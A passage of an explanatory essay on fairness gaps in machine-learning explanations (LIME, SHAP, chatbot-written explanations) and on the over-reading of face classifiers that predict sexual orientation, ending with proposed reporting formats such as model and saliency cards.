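Making the original model fairer cut the decision tree's gap on the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap measured by AUC was still 7.0 points. When pushed close to equal predicted pass rates for all groups, the model predicted that over 99% of students would pass, which made it easy to imitate but not very useful.

Neither the models nor the surrogates had been given sex or race, so the researchers checked whether the other inputs could be used to predict them. In all four datasets, a classifier could identify members of the smaller group better than chance. A surrogate can therefore draw on sex or race indirectly, which may be one cause of the gaps. When the researchers rebuilt the intensive-care models with ten inputs that carried little information about sex, the gaps in matching answers fell to at most 0.6 points, though gaps of up to 6.6 points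 in AUC remained for trees. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model with ten inputs is also simpler to imitate than one with 49.

### Other ways an explanation can be worse

In parallel work, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared explanations across groups on fidelity and other properties. They measured whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly (stability), whether repeating the method gives the same explanation (consistency), and how many features an explanation includes (sparsity). To measure fidelity, they usually made small random changes to every feature outside the explanation's top five. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has left out something important.

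Researchers tested six explanation methods on three datasets about credit, school performance and reoffending. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about eight expected by chance alone. Fidelity and sparsity differed most often, and consistency hardly ever did. Each comparison used only five averages per group, so the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

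SHAP showed significant differences in 30% of its comparisons, against 11% for LIME. SHAP had a perfect result in the other study, but that study measured fidelity differently. SHAP's contributions can add up to exactly the right total even when the wrong inputs are at the top of the list, and a rejected applicant would probably read only the top.

Dai and colleagues also point out that a difference in sparsity between groups may accurately reflect how the model works. If a model uses more information about one group, a faithful explanation for that group should be longer, and forcing all explanations to the same length would make some less faithful.

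### Is the explanation method to blame?

Several researchers have replied that the data or the model may cause these disparities. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this with LIME in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They used data on 20,000 simulated people so that they could change one property of the data at a time.

Group size mattered much less than one might expect. When the neural network was not given people's group membership, its fidelity gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. The gap grew most when the same input had a different meaning for each group, as income does in the lender example. In the most extreme version, the gap reached 27.6 points for a neural network that was not given group membership and 5.9 points for one that was. For logistic regression, it stayed below 1 point.

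Leaving sex or race out of a model is a common precaution against discrimination, but in this simulation it made the explanations much less equal. The effect does not seem to be general, because on the real Adult data, leaving gender out of the neural network slightly reduced the gap, from 7.8 points to 6.7.

The explanation method is not the only cause of a fidelity gap, but it clearly matters. In the first row of Balagopalan's table, the gap falls from 20.6 points to 2.4 if you replace just LIME with a GAM, or just the neural network with logistic regression. Mhasawade and colleagues also used LIME to explain a neural network trained on the Adult data, but with different settings and a balanced training set, and found a gap about a third as large. A fidelity gap therefore describes one combination of data, model, method and settings, and 20.6 points is not a property of LIME alone.

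According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, some gaps in accuracy come from differences between groups in the data, and it may be that no explanation method can remove them. Knowing the cause matters most to whoever has to fix the problem. It does little to excuse the explanations, because an applicant who receives the wrong reason is no better off if the fault lies in the data.

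### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar gaps in explanations of language models. The study used five fairly small models, including BERT and GPT-2, and six methods, including LIME and SHAP, that score each word by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Many of the test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital".

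The researchers measured the quality of each explanation in seven ways. One was to delete the words with the highest scores and see how far the model's confidence fell, since a good explanation should identify words the model relies on. Across 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference in explanation quality between male and female sentences, and in 54.8% the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

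The largest share of differences came from a task where the model identified the gender in a sentence, so the gendered words were the answer. Differences were less common when the models predicted reoffending, a task closer to real use.

To test whether biased training data caused the differences, Dhaini's team trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on only the balanced pairs. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference, so the team concluded that the explanation methods contribute to the problem.

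This experiment makes prejudice in the original training data an unlikely explanation, but the disparity could still come from the model. A network trained on balanced pairs could learn to detect "she" and classify everything else as male. Deleting "she" would then change its output, while deleting "he" would not. An accurate explanation would score differently for the two sentences because the model processes them differently. The study's results partly support this possibility, since different explanation methods often favoured the same gender for a given model.

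Stronger evidence against the methods comes from RoBERTa, the largest model in the study. On the gender task, most gradient-based methods gave about equally complex explanations for men and women, while LIME and SHAP almost always gave unequally complex ones. The model and the sentences were the same, so the difference must come from the methods.

The direction of the gaps varied. In the models trained from scratch, explanations scored better for the female sentences on several measures. Dhaini and colleagues tested only gender and only yes-or-no tasks, so their percentages are weak evidence about race or chatbots.

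Explanations can also match the words people would pick out as reasons better for some demographic groups than for others. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that this gap was largest for BERT and smallest for a version of RoBERTa trained to hide demographic information and to agree with people's reasons. But an explanation can match people's reasons without describing what the model did, so a smaller gap in this match does not mean a smaller gap in fidelity.

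### Explanations written by chatbots

Few loan applicants can interpret a list of SHAP values, so developers have begun using language models to turn the values into ordinary prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested whether this step treats groups equally. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. Five language models wrote explanations from the three most important SHAP values and the person's details. One explanation was that the applicant wanted a 48-month loan, much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

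The models wrote each explanation in three versions, with the person's sex, race or other protected attribute stated, left out, or swapped for another. This let the researchers separate two problems. First, particular values in a person's details triggered plausible but false statements in some explanations. Those values were more common in some groups, so the false statements were too, even when the models did not know anyone's group. Second, stating the attribute led the models to explain less, or write more negatively, about groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes link with worse outcomes.

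Using a more accurate language model removed the differences in false statements, and leaving out the attribute removed most of the other differences, but neither change was enough alone. Van den Bulck and colleagues assumed the SHAP values were correct, so any difference between groups in the accuracy of those values would add to the differences they found.

Other evidence about explanations in prose is weaker than it looks. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to justify the same decision for people with different names and reported highly significant differences on all eight measures. But the main test used only the size of each difference, not its direction. Almost any two texts differ a little in length or tone, so two names from the same group could have produced the same result.

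The comparisons that kept the direction are more informative, and they show small, mixed effects. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men. Muslim applicants got about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, but that result came from only eight scenarios. Explanations did not differ significantly by race.

Prose explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict how it will respond to similar questions. But this benefit could be smaller for some groups than it is on average, as can happen with fidelity.

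### Can explanations reveal unfair decisions?

Unequal explanations would matter less if explanations were good at exposing unfair models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech detectors in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They measured unfairness by swapping the group mentioned in a comment and recording how much the model's prediction changed. If a model gives an 80% probability that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but 60% when the word is "Christians", its unfairness on that comment is 20 percentage points. They then checked whether explanations gave high scores to the group words in comments that the model treated unfairly.

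The best explanation methods were good at identifying predictions that relied on bias. Researchers applied one of them to 4,000 predictions by the language model Qwen3 4B on comments mentioning race, and picked the half that seemed to depend most on the words referring to race. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other. Asking Qwen3 directly whether the predictions relied on bias did not help, because it flagged only 86 of them, and those were fairer than the rest.

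Part of this success is unsurprising because one of the best methods deletes the group word and measures how the prediction changes. Unfairness is defined here by a similar test, in which the group word is swapped for another. The approach also needs a list of group words, so it would miss a model that penalises a dialect.

Explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred comments ranked the models better, often with fewer resources. Wang and colleagues suspect that training or prompting a model to be less biased also changes its explanations, which would make explanation scores hard to compare between models.

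Explanations did help in training. When the researchers used them to penalise models for relying on group words, the models missed toxic comments about different groups at more equal rates, usually with little loss of accuracy. The researchers still measured fairness directly to set the strength of the penalty, so the explanations did not replace a direct test.

An explanation can therefore help an auditor find suspicious decisions by one model, but it can't prove that the model is fair. People can also deliberately shape explanations to make unfair decisions look fair.

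### What a bad explanation costs

Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who uses a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name and the patient's postcode. For male patients, the explanations show this reliance, so she ignores the model and uses her own judgement. For female patients, they wrongly indicate that the model relied on fever and heart rate, so she accepts its mistakes. The model is equally bad for men and women, but more women get the wrong diagnosis.

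A rejected loan applicant needs to know what to change or contest. In the lender example, the model rejects a young woman over missed rent payments, but she is told that her income was too low. She may spend a year looking for better-paid work, and if the record of missed payments is wrong, she won't know to correct it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems such as credit scoring, and a fluent explanation that gives the wrong reason would hardly satisfy it.

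There is little evidence about how often such harm happens. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. The researchers estimated that unequal explanations could cause over 200 wrong decisions among the 60,000 people who typically apply to US law schools each year. This estimate is rough at best, because its assumptions about how explanations affect people come from studies of a different task. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved, told MIT News (*In bias we trust?*) that the effect on decisions was only around one percentage point, but that such differences can add up over a lifetime.

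Closing the gap is not enough, because a surrogate that is right for only 64% of applicants of every age has no gap but is inaccurate for everyone. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for the worst-explained group. The lender's analyst could do this with a decision tree that first splits applicants by whether they have a long credit history, then uses income for those who do and rent payments for those who don't.

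## How researchers, users and the press over-read results

Even an accurate result misleads people who conclude more from it than the evidence supports. This mistake, known as over-reading, often starts with the researchers. In the best-known case, two Stanford researchers treated a classifier's accuracy as evidence for a theory about the origins of homosexuality.

### Predicting sexual orientation from photographs

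In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a computer could distinguish gay from straight people by their faces more accurately than humans could. They collected 35,326 photographs from a US dating website, about half showing people looking for a same-sex partner. They ran the photographs through VGG-Face, a network already trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, which turned each photograph into about 4,000 numbers. They trained a simple classifier to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. The numbers are a representation, so the classifier is a probe, like the ones that recover gender from a hiring model.

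Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, lists their main results. Each figure is an AUC, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Who or what judged the photographs | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, five photographs per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Classifier, outline of the face only | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Besides reporting accuracy, Wang and Kosinski claimed "strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory in an early version of their paper, as Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) recount in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. The theory attributes homosexuality to unusually low exposure to male hormones before birth in men, and unusually high exposure in women. The same hormones shape the face, so the theory predicts that gay men will have more feminine faces and lesbians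 more masculine ones.

To check this prediction, Wang and Kosinski trained a second classifier to tell men from women and used its output as a measure of femininity. It rated gay men's faces as more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces as more masculine than straight women's.

Neither result establishes a biological cause. An AUC of 0.81 shows that two sets of photographs differ, but many things besides hormones could explain the difference. The femininity score has the same weakness, because a classifier that separates men from women in photographs can rely on makeup as a cue. It may therefore rate a woman without eyeshadow as masculine, whatever the shape of her face.

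### Makeup, glasses and camera angle

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed that the classifier was detecting how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexuality. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay men and women both wore glasses more often than straight people.

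They then tested how well such answers could predict sexual orientation. For pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight (and tossing a coin if both or neither did) was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the classifier's 71% for women. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

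The survey also pointed to simpler explanations for details that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones. They had suggested that gay men might have fainter beards because of low hormone exposure in the womb. In the survey, young men attracted to men had beards and moustaches less often than other young men, but those in their 40s had them as often as other men, which fits fashion better than biology. They had also suggested that testosterone might explain straight men's darker skin, but the survey found that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

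The critics also suggested that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape. Photographing a face from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower than gay men do, their faces will look more "masculine" even if their bones are no different.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that makeup and glasses carry enough information to match the classifier's accuracy for women. This is a strong objection to the hormone theory, but it doesn't show that the classifier used that information. A hiring model may likewise encode gender without using it. The researchers also gave no corresponding figure for men, for whom the classifier was more accurate.

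### What the replications found

Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites, not limited to one race or country. He also trained a classifier on photographs so blurred that little remained except their main colours.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a face-recognition network | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial features | 62% | 72% |
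| Heavily blurred photographs | 63% | 72% |

Sexual orientation could be predicted as well from blurred photographs as from the positions of facial features, so much of the information has little to do with face shape. But Leuner's results also count against part of the criticism. He found no correlation between sexual orientation and head angle. When he tested portraits in which the critics had changed their own glasses, makeup and camera angle, the predictions stayed the same, though this test involved only a few people. He leaves open how much of the signal comes from face shape and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

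In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) covered more and more of each photograph until only a thin border of background was left. A classifier could still predict sexual orientation better than chance. It could also do so using only the average brightness of red, green and blue in the picture. Prenatal hormones can't plausibly explain predictions made from the background. But "better than chance" can be a small effect, so this doesn't show how much of the original accuracy came from the background.

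### The reply

In *Author Note*, a response to their critics that they last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. That is fair for the predictive results, but neither study replicates the original explanation, and Dawei Wang's is among the best evidence for a rival explanation.

The note states that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins". It says the results are consistent with the hormone theory but do not prove it, which is a much more modest claim than "strong support". Yet its most prominent reason for trusting the classifier is that the hormone theory predicts the differences the classifier found. Accepting both papers' arguments is circular, because the early paper used the classifier to support the theory and the note uses the theory to support the classifier.

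Their other arguments vary in strength:

- VGG-Face learnt to recognise people across different photographs, so it should ignore passing details such as expression. It doesn't ignore them completely. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a researcher who used its output to tell happy faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy.
- The classifier worked about as well on Facebook photographs. People choose those pictures too, so this doesn't rule out self-presentation. In an earlier study, people identified gay men with 58% accuracy from Facebook photographs, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures.
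- Heat maps show that the classifier concentrated on the face and ignored the background. A heat map that highlights the eyes can't show whether the classifier responded to their shape or to eyeshadow.
- The outline of the face alone was enough to do better than chance. This is the best evidence that face shape matters, especially since Leuner found no link with head angle. It still leaves other possible causes, such as weight.

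Their strongest point is that a government that wants to find gay people could use such a classifier even if grooming, rather than biology, fully explains its results, and that many of the choices that give people away are unconscious. Dawei Wang's results support this warning because they suggest that blurring or covering a photograph would not protect the person in it.

A dispute about the data is also unresolved. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had shared. The analysts could not reproduce the number of people in the original study, and when they shuffled the order of the data, every AUC fell below 0.57. Gelman had not checked their work. Wang and Kosinski had also removed some variables from the shared files and added noise to protect people's identities. An AUC that close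 to 0.5 could mean the original result was wrong, or that the shuffling had accidentally separated the faces from their labels. Leuner used a separate set of photographs, so the finding that dating pictures carry information about sexual orientation does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

### What 91% means for one person

An AUC of 0.91 means that the classifier correctly ranks 91% of pairs made up of one gay and one straight person, but people easily take it to mean that the classifier is right about 91% of people. Outside the experiment, most people are straight, so even a small error rate among them wrongly labels many people as gay.

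Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, suppose that 4% of people are gay and that a test correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Among 1,000 people, the test flags 36 of the 40 gay people as gay, but also 96 of the 960 straight people. Only 36 of the 132 people it flags, or 27%, are gay.

Kosinski and Wang reply that the classifier ranks people, so its user can choose how many to flag. Their example has 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each man.

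| Men flagged | Gay | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 |

A random sample of 100 men would include only seven gay men. Gelman and colleagues had written that the study did not suggest most of the people flagged would be gay, but the table shows that this depends on the cut-off. A short list would be mostly right but would miss most of the gay men. A longer list would be wrong about half the time. Both sides' calculations are correct, but a headline with a single percentage can't convey either of them.

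Gelman and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, to how such experiments isolate the face from its social setting. "Gaydar" originally meant gay people's ability to recognise one another, often through signals that others would miss. When researchers crop out the faces, choose gay people for half of them and require a yes-or-no answer, they remove the setting in which those signals make sense. This is partly why what remains looks like a fixed property of the face.

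### Politics, personality and crime

Kosinski's later work answers some of these criticisms. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people, who wore black T-shirts, removed their makeup and jewellery, shaved off any facial hair, pulled their hair back and kept a neutral expression. An algorithm then predicted how liberal or conservative each person was.

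After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.22, and human judges reached 0.21. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in political views, which is too weak to judge any one person's views. The same model predicted the politics of 3,401 politicians from ordinary photographs with a correlation of about 0.13.

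This is much better evidence of a link with the face itself, because grooming and camera angle can hardly explain it. The researchers still go a little too far when they connect politics to "inherent facial characteristics". They suggest that people may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so, that genes or upbringing may affect both face and politics, or that a person's habits may gradually change his face. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart. The researchers also adjusted for ethnicity crudely, using only two categories, "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian".

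In personality research, the name of a measurement can lead readers to over-read it. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) scored the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates on five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. These "Photo Big 5" scores predicted the graduates' pay, promotions and the rank of their business school. But the graduates never took a personality test, according to Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. The model had learnt from other people who had supplied both photographs and test results, and the researchers checked its accuracy on further datasets.

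The scores could therefore predict pay because they capture personality, or because employers pay more to people who look a certain way. If the second explanation is right, a firm that hired by these scores would automate an existing prejudice and call it a measure of character. The researchers say their study should not encourage the use of such scores in employment. A more cautious name for the scores would help. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which presents a similar system, describes its output as "perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality" and warns against using it for important decisions.

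Andrews and colleagues found researchers in several other fields making the same inference from a model's accuracy to a theory. One study claimed to detect "criminality" from Chinese identity photographs with 89.5% accuracy and without human bias. Its labels recorded who had been arrested, so they would include any bias in whom the police arrest. Another study claimed to detect lies in remote job interviews after testing four people.

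### High accuracy with no gay people in the data

A recent experiment shows that a classifier can do well by detecting only a stereotype. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) started with 1,002 AI-generated faces, so none belonged to a real person. They prompted two image models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, to make each face look gay or straight (and also Hispanic, Black, White or Asian) without adding people, flags or symbols.

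When asked whether a person in a photograph was gay, Gemini and GPT consistently refused to answer, often explaining that nobody could tell from appearance. They also refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. Yet Gemini carried out almost every request to change a face, and GPT carried out 70% to 83%, depending on the set of faces.

The researchers then trained new classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. These were right 83% to 88% of the time. As a control, they split the pictures from a single condition into two halves and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. Those classifiers were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

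The 88% accuracy on generated faces is as high as many of the figures for real photographs, but it can't reflect hormones or bone structure. The classifiers had learnt how the image models depict gay people. We can therefore infer little about the cause from accuracy alone. Wang and Kosinski's classifier may still have learnt more than a stereotype, because the people in their photographs really were gay or straight.

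### Do explanations help the people who use them?

Researchers have time to think about a result, but people who use explanations at work usually have to decide quickly. A clear chart may make them more confident without making their decisions more accurate.

Expertise offers only limited protection against over-reading results. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied data scientists who used two of the methods described earlier, generalized additive models (GAMs) and SHAP. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched eleven try to uncover such problems with these tools, and surveyed 197 more to test the findings on a larger scale. Jude (2020), in a summary written for a university course, reports that the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools, even though they would normally be expected to warn others.

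Researchers need a comparison to tell whether an explanation itself helps. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) borrowed an idea from medicine and gave some participants a placebo explanation. In a made-up example, people make the right decision 70% of the time with no explanation, 74% with a placebo and 75% with a real one. The real explanation would seem to add five percentage points if compared with none, but its content would account for only one, because the placebo adds the other four.

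In a large experiment, Dinu and colleagues found that explanations that score each input's contribution helped people make decisions only marginally, and sometimes led to worse decisions. The researchers attribute this to features of human thinking and of the setting. They do not conclude that explanations are always useless, but they object to the common practice of assuming that an explanation helps without testing it on people.

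*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that a language model's explanations help predict its answers. This need not conflict with the placebo study. Predicting a model's next answer requires knowing what the model tends to do, while deciding whether to accept its advice also requires knowing when it is wrong. An explanation could easily help with prediction without helping someone decide whether to accept the advice.

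People often mistake a contribution for advice. In the earlier loan example, SHAP attributed −25 percentage points to the length of an applicant's loan. The applicant might conclude that asking for a shorter loan would raise her chance of approval by 25 points. But a shorter loan has higher monthly payments, which the model may also count against her. SHAP explains an existing prediction and doesn't forecast what will happen if she changes an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this confusion between attribution and cause a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. According to the paper, most attribution methods measure associations and show causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

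### Charts that reassure a board

Managers often see only a chart that somebody else has prepared, rather than the model itself. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance and statistics at UNSW Business School and the Wharton School, examined what such charts can hide about models that set insurance prices. They looked at partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input, such as the driver's age.

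To draw the plot, a program takes every customer's record, changes the age to 20, runs the model on all the altered records and averages the results. It then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. Many of the altered records describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The average gives these the same weight as realistic ones, so the plot depends partly on how the model treats customers who could not exist.

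Huang, Hooker and a colleague showed that someone could change a model so that the plot looked neutral on age while the predictions for real customers stayed almost the same. A board that saw only the plot would believe the firm had dealt with the problem.

Their research shows that this can happen, but not how often. They altered the model on purpose, and they don't report catching an insurer doing so. An honest analyst's plot may also mislead by accident. Whenever two inputs are closely related, as age and driving experience are, the plot includes impossible customers, so a board can read it correctly and still be wrong about the prices the firm charges.

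### From the measurement to the headline

Researchers are the source of some of the exaggeration that journalists are often blamed for. In a 2012 experiment that Gelman and colleagues discuss, 24 students looked at 400 photographs of faces, half of them of gay people, and identified sexual orientation correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experimenters wrote for a wider audience that their work "shows that gaydar is indeed real".

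Wang and Kosinski's study received far more attention. *The Economist* featured it on its cover in September 2017 and ran the headline "Advances in AI Are Used To Spot Signs of Sexuality". The headline roughly describes what the classifier did with dating photographs, but a reader would probably imagine a machine that could pick out gay people in a crowd. At the other extreme, two large LGBTQ organisations called the study "junk science". More careful coverage included a commentary in *The Conversation*, which separated the classifier's accuracy from the explanation for it and pointed out that the hormone theory had drawn criticism for reviving old stereotypes.

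What readers learn from coverage of the neurons in OpenAI's CLIP can depend heavily on how far they read. *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021) reported the findings in the business magazine *Fortune*. Its opening paragraphs say that individual neurons can encode a particular concept, and compare this with a brain study in which one patient had a neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

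Further down, the article corrects the impression that each neuron has one meaning. Many neurons responded to several kinds of thing, and the researchers found no neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP could recognise photographs of the city. Someone who read only the headline and the opening would have missed this correction.

On bias, the article repeats OpenAI's descriptions of the three neurons discussed earlier and does not claim that CLIP had treated anyone unfairly. But it leaves out the research paper's caution that such neurons do not necessarily make a network prejudiced. It quotes Gabriel Goh, who led the research, as seeing "a lot of stereotyping in the model". Readers would naturally take that as a statement about how CLIP behaves, but most of the article's evidence concerns what activates its neurons.

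### How over-reading causes harm

The most direct harm is a false accusation, which can be made against a model or, with face classifiers, a person. In the example from Gelman and colleagues, the test wrongly flags 96 straight people in every 1,000. According to Datta and colleagues, sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 66 countries and can carry the death penalty in six, so a wrong guess could lead to someone's imprisonment or death. A correct guess could do the same, but exposing someone who really is gay violates their privacy even if no one over-reads the result, and better statistics would make that harm worse.

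The insurer's board is an example of false reassurance. Another is an auditor who asks an image model whether someone is gay, gets a polite refusal and concludes that the model has no stereotype to express. The "junk science" verdict carries a similar risk, because people who hear it may decide that photographs reveal nothing about sexual orientation, although both replications found otherwise. The evidence supports rejecting the hormone theory but not the privacy warning.

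The last kind of harm is that a stereotype gains scientific standing, which can happen even if nobody uses the classifier. The claim that gay men have feminine faces resembles a nineteenth-century theory, now widely discredited, that treated homosexuality as an inversion of gender. An accuracy figure makes that idea look like a discovery. Andrews and colleagues place such studies in the history of physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, which helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation. They argue that wrong theories about people lead to harmful policies, though they do not measure the influence of any of the recent studies.

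The idea has reached commercial products. Andrews and colleagues describe software, marketed to defence contractors, that supposedly identifies terrorists, paedophiles and bingo players by their faces. A writer for the McGill Office for Science and Society tried a consumer app that told him his broad jaw meant he "commits long term". The app's flattery is harmless enough, but the same reasoning would do harm if employers or the police used it.

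Researchers disagree about whether publishing such work reduces these harms. Kosinski and Wang argue that companies and governments already have the technology, so the people at risk deserve to know about it. But Leuner reports that Todorov fears even discussing the possibility could encourage repressive governments to try it, whether or not it works. Both positions are compatible with publishing the accuracy and leaving out the theory. The accuracy is enough to warn people about the risk to their privacy, and most of the damage to gay people's reputation comes from the theory.

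## Presenting results so that they are harder to misread

A reader who sees the label "immigration neuron" can't tell whether researchers tested it on thousands of pictures or guessed it from ten. Researchers could show which by publishing a short, standard record with every unit they name. Most formats proposed so far describe whole models or explanation methods rather than single units, and there is little evidence about whether they prevent misreading.

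### What to publish with a label

Each item in this table would help prevent a kind of error that has already come up.

| Item | What to state | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data searched | The collection, its size and its language | Taking a pattern in one corpus for the unit's general meaning |
| Source of the label | Who or what wrote it, and what they saw first | Treating a guess as a measurement |
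| Score | The scoring method and the texts it used | Accepting "teenagers" for a feature that responds only to teenage crime |
| Examples across the range | Weak, medium and strong activations | Naming a neuron "Africa" when it mostly responds to people's appearance |
| Counterexamples | Inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit, and the reverse | Missing the coffins behind a "coffee" label |
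| Random baseline | The same method applied to an untrained network or random directions | Crediting the model with a pattern the method finds anywhere |
| Results by group | Separate results for each group of people | Hiding a badly explained group in a good average |
| Uncertainty | How much results vary, and the smallest effect the test could detect | Reporting "no bias" when the test was underpowered |
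| Effect on outputs | How answers change when someone steers the unit, including side effects | Assuming that the model uses whatever it encodes |
| Claims not supported | Conclusions that readers might wrongly draw | Reading a unit's name as an accusation |

A program that labels features already has most of the information for the first four items, so publishing it takes little extra work. The score needs the most explanation because van der Ben and colleagues found that a new random sample of examples can reorder label scores almost completely. A score of 87 out of 100 means little unless readers know how much it varies between samples.

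Results broken down by group should also cover combinations of groups. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men as factory workers. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. An auditor who tests a feature separately for gender and race could make the same mistake.

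Researchers can partly automate the test of a feature's effect on outputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces a way to score features by the effects of changing them. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which researchers should not assign a meaning to part of a model until they have run interventions that match the claimed role, even if the model needs that part for a task and a probe can read the relevant information from it.

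### Cards for models and explanation methods

The best-known format is the model card, a one- or two-page summary that Mitchell and colleagues proposed to accompany a released model. Its nine sections cover topics such as intended use, training data, and results by group with a measure of uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues recommend basing group labels on what people say about themselves, or clearly marking the labels as "perceived".

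"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles, which shows how stating a program's limits can prevent readers from over-interpreting its results. The card warns against using the program to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether someone appeared to be smiling. It also discloses that strangers judged each person's age and gender from the photograph, that gender had only two categories, and that the data lacked skin type. When the program classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

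*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) presents a reporting format for explanation methods. It has 36 items in five groups: what a method can explain, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, how safe it is, and how its developers tested it. Two items are directly relevant to over-reading. Developers should tell users when an explanation does not describe causes, and they should list sources of uncertainty, such as a method's reliance on artificial data.

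*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a card to document each method that scores how much parts of an input matter, such as the pixels of an image. The card's ten attributes include whether the method gives the same answer every time, whether its output changes when someone randomises the model's weights, and how much its results depend on the user's settings. For example, the popular method integrated gradients compares an image with a "blank" one, and users commonly choose solid black. In an X-ray, black pixels can indicate a fracture, so with this setting the method would treat the fracture as unimportant. A hospital that read the card would know to choose another blank image or another method.

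More recent proposals fill particular gaps. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card with one part that describes an explanation method and another that reports how well it performs. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) would require anyone who introduces a test for judging explanations to disclose whether it relies on a substitute task, a study of ordinary users, or experts doing their real work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers AI evaluations in general, presents the same information differently to different kinds of reader.

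### Public pages for single features

A page on Neuronpedia is the closest existing thing to a record for a single unit. Neuronpedia is a public website where visitors can search over 50 million features and other units. Its pages show the examples that activate a feature most strongly and how often the feature activates. Visitors can also test the feature on their own text, vote on labels and add their own.

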